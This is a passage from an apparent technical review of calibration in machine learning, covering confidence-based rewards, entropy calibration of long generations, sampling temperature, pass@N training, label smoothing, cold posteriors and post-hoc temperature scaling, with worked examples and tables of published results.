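In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar division by subject. Qwen models improved under self-generated rewards in mathematics and science, which their pretraining had covered well. They didn't improve on graph problems, and Llama models failed in all three areas. The failing models often reached right answers through steps that didn't support them. More varied output didn't help by itself, but fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on worked reasoning did, especially after extra pretraining on mathematics.

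To be useful as a reward in GRPO, a model's confidence also has to separate right responses from wrong ones within the same problem, because GRPO compares responses to the same problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this ability differs from knowing which problems are easy. Suppose a model gets nine out of ten attempts right on one problem and one out of ten on another. It is equally confident in every attempt at the same problem, but more confident on the first problem than on the second. Its confidence has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 responses but 0.5 within each problem, so it would give GRPO no training signal.

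They tested five recent reasoning models on AIME and GPQA. Every confidence measure was better at identifying problems the model could solve than at picking out right responses to a given problem. For Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and the larger of two Gemma 4 models, scores based on entropy or the top token's probability were near or below chance at picking out right responses. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were near chance. These models have already been through extensive post-training, which may have used up most of the gains that confidence rewards can bring. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that entropy minimization helped a base model most and harmed one already trained with reinforcement learning.

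## Fluency, diversity and repeated attempts

On short questions, a base model's probabilities are often well calibrated, and sharpening them improves accuracy but worsens calibration. With long text, a lower temperature can instead improve calibration, because a base model becomes more and more uncertain as it writes an article at temperature 1. But too much certainty is harmful when a user wants a random choice or many different attempts at a problem.

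### Why long samples fall apart

In pretraining, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote. When it generates, it predicts each token from its own text, including its mistakes. If one token in a thousand sends the text off course, about 10% of 100-token passages and 63% of 1,000-token passages will contain such a token. After that token, the model has to continue a kind of text that was rare in its training data, so its next-token probabilities spread out and more odd tokens follow.

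Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, blamed incoherent sampled text on the unreliable tail of the distribution, the many tokens that each have a very small probability. They also found that searching for the most likely text produces bland writing or repetitive loops. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. If the next word is "dog" with probability 0.60, "cat" with 0.30 and "horse" with 0.06, and thousands of other words share the remaining 0.04, a threshold of 0.95 keeps only the first three.

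*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why such cutoffs work. It proved that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that each sampled token has a nonzero probability in real text.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured the growing uncertainty directly in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. Cao and colleagues report that they found a model's entropy per token starts equal to its log loss on human text and rises as the text gets longer. They also proved that if a model is within a distance ε of the true distribution, the two quantities can differ by as much as ε + √(εt) at token t. With ε = 0.01, that limit is 0.11 at the first token and 1.01 at the hundredth.

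### Entropy calibration and model size

Write p* for the distribution of human text and p̂ for the model. A model is entropy-calibrated if

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \hat p}\,[-\log \hat p(y)]}_{\text{entropy}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}\,[-\log \hat p(y)]}_{\text{log loss}}$$

Both sides use the model's own probabilities, but the left side averages over text the model wrote and the right side over text people wrote. The calibration error is the left side minus the right, and a positive error means the model is too uncertain when it writes.

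Cao and colleagues measured this error in base models from four families, with roughly half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems, writing up to 1,024 tokens each time. Log loss on the human-written versions stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a passage, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising.

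They then fitted a power law, in which the error is proportional to model size raised to the power s. If s is zero, larger models are no better.

| Text | Word-frequency exponent α | Predicted s | Measured s, older families | Measured s, newer families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.50 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

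Across the families, s averages around −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. A model 100 times larger would therefore have about 21% less error on prose and 75% less on code.

The predictions come from a simplified model of how text derails. Suppose the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, and a learner counts m tokens of training text. The learner writes normally until it produces a token that it saw exactly once in training, and everything after that is close to random. The chance of producing such a token at any step is proportional to

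$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

The share of items seen only once, the singleton rate, also appears in the theory of hallucination. For code, with α = 1.5, a thousand times more data makes these tokens ten times rarer. For prose, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to zero, because new rare words appear in a larger body of text about as fast as the old ones become familiar.

Three kinds of text are too few to establish the relationship. The formula also requires α to be above 1, so the predicted worsening on Wikipedia means little. Most of the developers don't publish how much training data they used, so Cao and colleagues had to use model size instead. They suspect that newer model families do better partly because developers finish pretraining on cleaner, less varied text.

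### What a lower temperature fixes and what it costs

Cao and colleagues also tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8. Each reduction lowered the entropy of the generated text and raised log loss on human text. The temperature that brought the calibration error to zero was similar for small and large models, which may be why developers use similar settings for both.

The rise in log loss is expected, because pretraining has already minimized log loss at temperature 1, and changing the temperature can improve it little or not at all on human text. The excess uncertainty appears only when the model is continuing its own text, but a lower temperature changes the probabilities on human text too. Nucleus sampling does even worse by this measure, because people sometimes use a word that the cutoff has removed, which makes the log loss infinite.

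A temperature of 0.9 can therefore make a base model overconfident on trivia questions while improving its entropy calibration on essays. Sharpening can help or harm calibration, depending on the kind of calibration and the length of the output.

Neither improvement makes the text true. Cao and colleagues printed samples from Qwen2.5-14B at different levels of entropy. One of the lowest-entropy samples was nearly a copy of the Wikipedia article about an episode of *The Office*, and the highest-entropy samples were gibberish. Samples in the middle read well, but one gave 13 August as the date of a television show's debut and 19 August as the date of "the following evening".

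Instruction tuning acts much like lowering the temperature, reducing entropy and raising log loss. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effect was stronger in larger models, and the largest ended up with less entropy than log loss, so post-training had moved its uncertainty from too high to too low. This overshoot may not be general. In Llama 3, instruction tuning seemed to increase the calibration error, although Cao and colleagues suspect that their software split that family's text into tokens incorrectly.

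### Calibrating without the cost

In principle, a model can have the right entropy without a higher log loss. Braverman and colleagues showed that adjusting the temperature of whole texts is enough. The result is the power distribution, written p_a here, and the slope of its log loss with respect to a is

$$\frac{dL}{da}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}[-\log \hat p(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_a}[-\log \hat p(y)]$$

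At the value of a that minimizes log loss, the slope is zero, so the two averages are equal. Multiplying both by a and adding the logarithm of the rescaling constant turns the first into the log loss of p_a and the second into its entropy. These are therefore equal too, which means the new model is entropy-calibrated. Its log loss is no higher than before, because a = 1, which gives the original model, was one of the options.

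As with power sampling, the exact calculation is out of reach, so Cao and colleagues replace it with a rule for one token at a time:

$$\text{new probability of } v \;\propto\; \hat p(v)^{1+\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha h(v)}$$

Here h(v) is the future entropy, the model's total uncertainty about the text it would write after v, and α now stands for the strength of the adjustment. Suppose two tokens each have probability 0.5, with future entropies of 1 and 3. With α = 0.5, their probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. Ordinary temperature scaling would leave them equal, even though the second is more likely to lead to incoherent text.

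Their procedure starts at the last token and works backward. At each position it chooses the α that minimizes log loss, then trains a predictor of future entropy for use at the position before. For texts of T tokens, they prove that the final calibration error is at most

$$2T\delta+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+\alpha_t)\,\varepsilon$$

where δ is the predictors' average error and ε is the largest slope that remains after choosing each α. The log loss is never higher than the original model's.

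The proof assumes that an efficient algorithm can learn to predict future entropy accurately on new text. This is plausible because the target is a single number, but Cao and colleagues didn't test it. The procedure is also far from practical because it needs a separate predictor for each combination of position and vocabulary token, which is about 100 million predictors for 1,024 positions and 100,000 tokens. The theorem suggests that the trade-off comes from the low-compute methods now in use rather than from language modelling itself.

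### Success over many attempts

Some problems have answers that a computer can check, such as a program with a set of tests or a proof in a formal language. A developer can then let the model try many times and keep any attempt that passes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, known as pass@N, is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Reducing a right answer's probability from 5% to 0.1% lowers single-attempt accuracy by only 4.9 percentage points, but it cuts the chance of getting at least one right answer in 50 independent attempts from 92% to 5%. Getting back to 92% would take about 2,560 attempts.

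Sharpening can do this. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sharpening with a = 4 raised single-attempt accuracy from 46% to 58%, but lowered the chance of finding the right answer within ten attempts from 96% to 74%, because the model rarely gave the second and third answers. The same effect may explain why base models caught up with their reinforcement-trained versions over many attempts in the comparison by Yue and colleagues.

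For many attempts, even a calibrated model is too confident. Suppose there are two candidate answers and the favoured one is right with probability t. The probability q that the model should give it to maximize pass@N satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\left(\frac{t}{1-t}\right)^{1/(N-1)}$$

for N of at least 2. If t is 0.9, the best values are as follows.

| Attempts | Best probability for the favoured answer |
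|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 11 | 55% |

In this case calibrated probabilities are ideal only when the model gets exactly two attempts. The model should be overconfident with one attempt and underconfident with more than two. For more candidates, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, prove upper and lower bounds on the optimal probability for the top candidate, and both bounds fall as the number of attempts grows.

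### When more training makes repeated attempts worse

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B with log loss on 12,000 competition mathematics problems. The model learned to answer immediately, without reasoning. The table shows the percentage of 500 test problems solved after each epoch (one pass through the training data).

| Epoch | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
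|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

With each epoch, single-attempt accuracy rose but success over 256 or more attempts fell. The model assigned increasing probability to its greedy answer, although only a small portion of its very confident answers were right. For a 70-billion-parameter model, success over about 4,000 attempts fell by about as much, from 84.2% to 65.9%.

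Training on the easiest problems did the most harm. Near the end of the first epoch, an update on new problems from the dataset's easiest difficulty level already made success over 256 attempts less likely.

These numbers partly measure how widely the model guesses. On the 2024 AIME, success over about 4,000 attempts fell from 80.5% for the first-epoch model to 35.8%. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 4,000 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 98% of the time. The 80.5% is therefore not evidence of mathematical ability.

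When the training data included worked solutions, success over 64 attempts fell much less, from 61.7% after three epochs to 60.9% after five. The model's confidence in its most common answer also rose less, as expected if overconfidence causes the decline.

Repeated training with log loss can also inflate confidence outside mathematics. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that average token probabilities often rose from one epoch of fine-tuning to the next while the quality of the same answers fell.

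### A loss that limits confidence

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to train on the quantity that matters at test time. Their loss, direct coverage optimization, is minus the logarithm of pass@N for each training answer:

$$-\log\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)$$

At N = 1 this is ordinary log loss. For larger N, it multiplies each example's usual update by

$$F=\frac{N\,p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

With N = 256, an answer with a probability of 0.1% still gets 88% of the usual update. An answer at 1% gets 21%, and one at 5% gets almost none. Training therefore does little to raise an answer's probability once N attempts are likely to include it, and concentrates on harder problems.

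The new loss limited confidence and raised success over many attempts, but it lowered success over a few. No single setting was best everywhere, and the best N in training was usually close to the number of attempts in the test. With worked solutions, N = 64 and five epochs of training, the new loss reached 64.3% success over 64 attempts, compared with 60.9% for log loss. On a single attempt, it reached 7.8%, compared with 9.9% for log loss.

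Formal proofs are a stricter test because a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass the checker. Chen and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models to write proofs in the language Lean, and limited their confidence at each step. With about 4,000 attempts, the best of these models proved 56.5% of test theorems from Lean's mathematical library, only slightly more than the 55.6% for a model trained with log loss. Combining five models trained with different limits helped more. Together they proved 62.2%, compared with 57.0% for the log-loss model with the same total number of attempts. The models succeed on different theorems because some limits favour long proofs with few options at each step, while others favour short proofs with many.

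In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B-Instruct. Training for 64 attempts raised success over 64 attempts from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 15.8% to 13.5%. They also applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, where success over 32 attempts rose from 35.8% to 40.0%.

They also derived a version for majority voting, which needs no checker. An answer with probability 0.35 usually wins a large vote if its strongest rival has 0.10, so there is little reason to push its probability toward 1. Their best model scored 26.2% with 64 votes, against 23.9% for ordinary training. The 2.3-point gap is only slightly larger than each score's standard error of about 2 points, so the evidence for voting is weaker.

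Log loss isn't always the cause of poor results over many attempts. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how often a model makes a good response at least N times rarer than it is in the training distribution. When that happens, about N attempts will tend to miss the response. The paper proves that training on log loss tends to keep such cases uncommon, even when the log loss is still poor. But in a graph-reasoning task, these cases could become more common while the model kept getting closer to the true distribution on average.

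Suppose training makes the right response 22% more likely on nine prompts out of ten and only a quarter as likely on the tenth. Average log loss falls by about 0.04, but repeated attempts at the tenth prompt now succeed much less often. Choosing the version of a model with the lowest log loss can therefore be a mistake if developers plan to use many attempts per prompt.

Raising the temperature is a simpler way to restore variety. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that a higher temperature changes a next-token distribution less than any other way of increasing its entropy by the same amount, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (the extra log loss from using one distribution in place of another). Its method uses the flattened distribution as a training target. However, a higher temperature also raises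 the chance that a rare token will derail a long solution.

### Drawing from a stated distribution

Some requests call for a particular spread of answers. If a user asks a model to simulate tossing a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a good model outputs "heads" in 60% of its replies. Sharpening with a = 4 would raise that to 84%, and greedy decoding would raise it to 100%.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning can teach models to sample from a stated distribution. They used 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, nearly all already post-trained for chat or instruction following. Each training prompt named a distribution and its parameters and asked for one random number. They trained on 24 types of distribution and held back 12 others for testing, including a mixture with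 four separate peaks.

They compared two training methods. One draws a number from the distribution and trains on it with ordinary log loss, repeating this many times for each prompt. The other calculates the correct probability of every next token. Suppose the possible outputs are 7, 10, 11 and 12, all equally likely, and each digit is one token. The first token should be "7" with probability 1/4 and "1" with probability 3/4. After "1", the digits "0", "1" and "2" should each have probability 1/3.

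Baldelli and colleagues measured the error by drawing 1,000 numbers per prompt, sorting them, and comparing each with the value expected at its rank. Both methods cut this error by a median factor of two to four, including on the unfamiliar distributions. No sampling temperature gave the original models both valid numbers and an equally good fit. Even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, only the smallest original model beat both of its fine-tuned versions.

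The training also affected requests such as "name a random city", where nobody can list every valid answer in advance. The table shows the percentage of distinct answers when a model answered the same request 100 times, averaged over 102 requests.

| Model | Original | Trained on token probabilities | Trained on sampled numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10.9 | 49.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.8 | 40.1 | 30.0 |
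| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.2 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4 | 18.8 | 17.9 |

Variety rose significantly in eight of the 12 models and fell in three, including both Llama models. More variety didn't always make the answers more useful. On a test that rewards answers for being both different and good, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 3.8 to 2.2 with the token-probability method and to 2.6 with the other method.

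In most cases, the models predicted ordinary text about as well as before, or better, so the training doesn't simply flatten every distribution. The clearest decline was in arithmetic reasoning, where GSM8K scores dropped substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short replies without reasoning made the models less likely to work through problems. They recommend an ordinary random number generator for a distribution that a user can write down, since it is exact and uses less computation.

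## The argument that overconfidence comes with good generalization

A model generalizes well if it does well on examples it didn't see in training. Image classifiers often become more accurate on new pictures and more overconfident at the same time. This suggests that developers should let the confidence rise and correct it afterwards. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. After a model fits its training data, more training keeps improving the boundary between categories and keeps raising confidence.
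2. This extra training can make the model more accurate on new examples while its log loss gets worse.
3. Holding confidence down during training can erase useful differences between examples.
4. A temperature fitted after training can repair calibration without changing any answer.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers built before 2025. It supports all four premises to some extent, but it doesn't show that overconfidence itself makes a model generalize better. Only some of the evidence applies to language models.

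### Why training keeps raising confidence

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and adds the results to get a logit. With two categories, it predicts the first if the logit is positive and the second if it is negative. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a logit z into the probability of the first category.

Multiplying all the weights by ten turns a logit of 2 into 20 and a logit of −0.5 into −5. No logit changes sign, so every decision stays the same, but the classifier's confidence in the first example rises from 88% to 99.9999998%.

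If a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights always lowers the log loss, so training never reaches a minimum. Increasing the logit of a correctly classified example from 2 to 20 lowers its loss from 0.127 to about 0.000000002. On a new example that the classifier gets wrong, the same tenfold increase raises the loss from 2.13 to 20.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where this growth leads. They studied data that some linear classifier can separate perfectly, and gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. After t steps, the weights are

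$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t)$$

where ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t, if at all. The vector ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Nothing in the loss mentions this distance, so the preference for it is an inductive bias of gradient descent.

The bias arises because the gradient weights an example with logit z in the right direction by roughly e^(−z). If two examples have logits of 3 and 5, the first counts about seven times as much. Doubling the weights makes the logits 6 and 10, and the first then counts about 55 times as much. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary increasingly dominate the gradient, which moves the boundary away from them.

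This process is slow. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction usually falls only in proportion to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance. This helps explain why a classifier can keep improving on new examples after its training loss is tiny.

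In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the result to some deep networks, as described in *Position* (2026). They also found that margins in small image networks kept growing after the networks had fitted their training data.

### Better accuracy with worse log loss

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported direct evidence for the second premise in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They trained a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Late in training, the log loss on test pictures rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

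For example, suppose a classifier with two categories gets 71 of 100 test pictures right and is 80% confident in every answer. After more training, it gets 73 right and is 99% confident in every answer. Its log loss doubles from 0.63 to 1.25, because the loss on each of the 27 remaining mistakes is now 4.6. If we replace each classifier's confidence with its actual accuracy, the losses become 0.60 and 0.58, so the later classifier is slightly better.

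Making a network deeper or wider also tended to lower its error rate and raise its ECE. Guo and colleagues found that strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration beyond the setting with the best accuracy. They didn't claim to have shown cause and effect.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, turn this into a practical method. They split log loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the confidences. In an image network trained on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten categories, the two errors were lowest at different epochs, so stopping at the epoch with the lowest total loss minimized neither.

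Their method estimates refinement error by fitting a temperature after every epoch and measuring the loss that remains. It keeps the epoch with the lowest remaining loss and then corrects the confidences. This gave a lower final loss on several kinds of network and data. The method works with any training procedure and changes only the rule for choosing when to stop.

### What holding confidence down can erase

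Label smoothing is a common way to restrain confidence during training. Instead of asking for a probability of 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, it sets the targets to

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}}=(1-\alpha)\,y_k+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where y_k is the original target for category k, K is the number of categories and α is the amount of smoothing. With ten categories and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the correct category's logit is log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, above each of the others. Confidence now has a resting point.

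Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing cut the expected calibration error of a CIFAR-100 classifier from 0.150 to 0.024. Fitting a temperature after ordinary training did about as well, reducing the error to 0.021.

But smoothing also pulls all the training pictures of a category into a tight cluster, equally far from every other category's cluster. After ordinary training, a network's internal activity shows how much a particular poodle resembles a tench, a kind of fish, but smoothing removes almost all of this information.

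The loss can matter in distillation, where a small "student" network learns to copy the probabilities of a larger "teacher". Müller and colleagues trained a teacher to recognize handwritten digits, using label smoothing instead of another technique for preventing overfitting. The teacher's error fell from 0.67% to 0.59%, but its student's error rose from 0.74% to 0.91%.

Other researchers dispute that label smoothing generally harms distillation. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) describes a 2021 study by Shen and colleagues that found the two compatible. The 2022 paper argues that problems arise when a student copies a smoothed teacher at a high temperature, which makes the student mix up similar categories.

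In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) make the most direct case against restraining confidence. They compared ordinary log loss with three alternatives: label smoothing, a penalty on large logits, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already gets right with confidence. They then fitted a temperature to each trained model. The table shows ECE in percent before and after that correction.

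| Data | Log loss | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 3.0 → 0.7 | 1.8 → 1.4 | 1.9 → 1.2 | 1.0 → 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4 → 1.0 | 2.7 → 2.5 | 2.9 → 2.7 | 3.0 → 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.5 → 1.4 | 2.3 → 1.4 | 8.1 → 3.9 | 2.3 → 2.1 |
| News posts (20 Newsgroups) | 20.8 → 3.1 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 13.3 → 2.7 | 3.8 → 3.8 |

Ordinarily trained models had the worst calibration before temperature scaling and usually the best after it. To find out why, Wang, Feng and Zhang measured the difficulty of each training example by the epoch from which it stayed correctly classified. After ordinary training, the logits covered a wide range and partly reflected this difficulty. In the restrained models, the logits for easy and hard examples fell in a narrow range, so temperature scaling could improve calibration less.

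The result has exceptions. Label smoothing did as well as ordinary training on CIFAR-100, and the logit penalty did better on the news posts. The comparison also somewhat favours ordinary training, because the researchers chose the strength of each restraint for the lowest ECE before the correction. A milder restraint might have done better after the correction.

An "inverse" focal loss, which gives more weight to confident examples, beat ordinary log loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling. On the news posts, a mild version of the usual focal loss was best, so more overconfidence in training isn't always better.

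ECE doesn't measure discrimination, which later studies measured with AUROC. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which label smoothing lowered ECE from 4.8% to 3.9% but also lowered AUROC from 90% to 78%.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found a similar drop in AUROC on CIFAR-10, from 90.8% to 81.9%. Focal loss left AUROC almost unchanged at 90.7%, so the size of the drop depends on the method.

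Some changes to training improve both calibration and discrimination. Zhu and colleagues trained networks to reach "flat" regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. This lowered confidence in wrong answers while largely preserving it in right ones. Hu and colleagues gave a related explanation for why averaging a base model's weights with those of its post-trained version helps.

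### Does high confidence itself improve accuracy?

Dividing a linear classifier's weights by ten at the end of training would remove most of its confidence without changing any of its decisions, so its accuracy doesn't depend on its final level of confidence.

The growth in logits could still matter during training, because larger logits let the examples nearest the boundary dominate the weight updates. But a classifier can reach the same boundary without extreme confidence. A support vector machine finds the maximum-margin boundary that Soudry and colleagues describe by looking for the smallest weights that give every training example a logit of at least 1 in the right direction. The logistic function converts a logit of 1 to a confidence of only 73%.

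In experiments, restraining a model's confidence has not consistently lowered its accuracy. Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10, raised it from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and left it at 80.9% on the larger ImageNet dataset. Wang, Feng and Zhang found that it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.6% to 63.7%. Focal loss lowered accuracy much more, including by almost 14 points on the news posts, but it also changes which examples the model learns from, so this doesn't isolate the effect of restraining confidence.

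In machine translation, limiting a model's confidence during training helped more than correcting it afterward. Label smoothing raised an English-to-German model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 25.3 to 25.8. Müller and colleagues compared smoothed and ordinary models at many temperatures, and found that raising the ordinary model's temperature improved its translations slightly, but never to the smoothed model's level. This is evidence, from a task where the model writes text token by token, against always waiting until after training to correct overconfidence.

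Overconfidence can also arise without any benefit. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) studied logistic regression, the linear classifier above trained with log loss. Even under ideal conditions, where a logistic model had generated the data and there were many more examples than weights, the classifier was overconfident at every confidence level above one half.

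The cause is estimation error. Let w* be the true weights, ŵ the learned ones (now fitted to a finite sample) and θ the angle between them. When the classifier reports a logit z, the true probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z}\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w^*\rVert}{\lVert \hat w\rVert}\cos\theta\; z+\lVert w^*\rVert\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right]$$

where σ is the logistic function, the bars denote a vector's length, and Z is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Z stands for the relevant evidence that the learned weights miss. Suppose both vectors have length 2 and the angle between them is 26 degrees. When the classifier reports 88%, it is right only about 83% of the time.

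Bai and colleagues prove that overconfidence is roughly proportional to d/n, the number of features divided by the number of examples. Doubling the data therefore roughly halves the overconfidence. More data also tends to bring the learned direction closer to the true one, which improves accuracy, so in this case better generalization comes with less overconfidence. The proof assumes normally distributed features and no penalty on large weights. They also construct a different model in which the same kind of training leads to underconfidence at some confidence levels.

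### Cold posteriors and label noise

Another apparent case for overconfidence comes from Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks, each with different weights. Each network counts in proportion to its posterior probability, which combines how well it explains the training data (the likelihood) with how plausible it was beforehand (the prior).

A "cold" posterior raises these probabilities to the power 1/T, with T below 1, and rescales them. Sampling temperature does the same arithmetic on the probabilities of answers instead of whole networks. Setting T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power.

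The rules of probability imply that a temperature of T = 1 should work best if the assumptions are right. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) found that lower temperatures worked better. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 0.1 gave clearly better accuracy and log loss, and even T = 0.0001 beat T = 1. On film reviews, the best range was about 0.01 to 0.2.

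The cold posteriors also had a better Brier score and ECE on CIFAR-10, so their predictions were better calibrated. When Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data that matched the model's assumptions, T = 1 was best. The success of cold posteriors therefore doesn't necessarily show that overstating the evidence helps a model generalize.

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, argue that the usual assumptions allow for far too much label noise. Suppose that, before seeing a picture's label, all possible probabilities for its C categories are equally plausible. After one label, the expected probability of the labelled category is only 2/(C + 1), or about 2% with 100 categories. Yet nearly all the labels in these image collections are correct. If we raise the likelihood to the power 1/T, the expected probability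 becomes

$$\frac{1+1/T}{C+1/T}$$

which is about 50% at T = 0.01 and 91% at T = 0.001. A real network's prior changes these numbers, but the direction is the same: cooling tells the model to trust its labels.

Kapoor and colleagues then built a model in which they could directly specify how noisy the labels are. It matched or beat the cold posterior without cooling. On this account, the ordinary posterior was too uncertain about the training labels, and cooling corrected this. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) supports this view by arguing that cooling helps only when the ordinary posterior underfits the data.

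Researchers still disagree about where the wrong assumption comes from. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) points to the practice of building image collections only from pictures on which several labellers agree. Suppose each of three labellers independently calls a blurry picture a cat with probability 0.8 and a dog otherwise. When all three agree, the label is "cat" 98.5% of the time, so the labels that are kept are much more predictable than a single person's judgment.

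*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) instead attributes the effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each picture, because the effect disappeared without it. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation, data augmentation or the prior alone, so the effect may have no single cause.

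Base models that reason step by step through grade-school mathematics are similar in one respect: sharpening helps them by correcting underconfidence.

### Correcting confidence afterwards

Temperature scaling divides all of a trained model's logits by one number, τ, before converting them into probabilities. Dividing by τ leaves the top answer unchanged. Developers choose the τ that gives the lowest log loss on separate examples with known answers. With τ = 10, the logit of 20 from the earlier example returns to 2.

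In Guo and colleagues' tests, a single temperature cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. A far more flexible correction, with thousands of parameters, overfitted the separate examples and raised the ECE to 25.49%. The single temperature worked well because most of the overconfidence came from logits that were too large by a similar factor.

This success depends on the assumption, which Guo and colleagues state, that the examples used for fitting come from the same distribution as the test examples. Suppose a language model is 98% confident on every two-option question, a logit of 4. It gets 88% of history questions right, so fitting on history gives τ = 2, which lowers its confidence to 88%. If it gets only 62% of medical questions right, the same correction leaves it 26 points overconfident on them. If it gets 98% of spelling questions right, the correction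 makes it 10 points underconfident on questions where it had been calibrated.

Jin, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (August 2026), using four language models that had been through preference training. The multiple-choice test questions covered general knowledge, medicine and science. In one setting, the fitting data came from Alpaca, a collection of general requests and replies, and in the other it came from the same kind of multiple-choice questions as the test.

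| Model | Accuracy | ECE, no correction | ECE, temperature from Alpaca | ECE, temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 66.8% | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 44.7% | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.7% | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on similar questions worked well for all four models. The one fitted on Alpaca made calibration worse for Llama and Vicuna, helped Mistral a little, and worked almost as well for OLMo as the one from similar questions. A mismatched temperature can worsen calibration by sharpening probabilities that were already too extreme, or by flattening them so much that the model becomes underconfident.

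Jin and colleagues propose changing the model instead. Their method, CALM, trains on log loss while adjusting a temperature and offset for each token in the vocabulary. It chooses these adjustments to make the model's predictions on a separate set of questions as uncertain as possible, while the training loss keeps the predictions useful. The separate questions don't need labeled answers.

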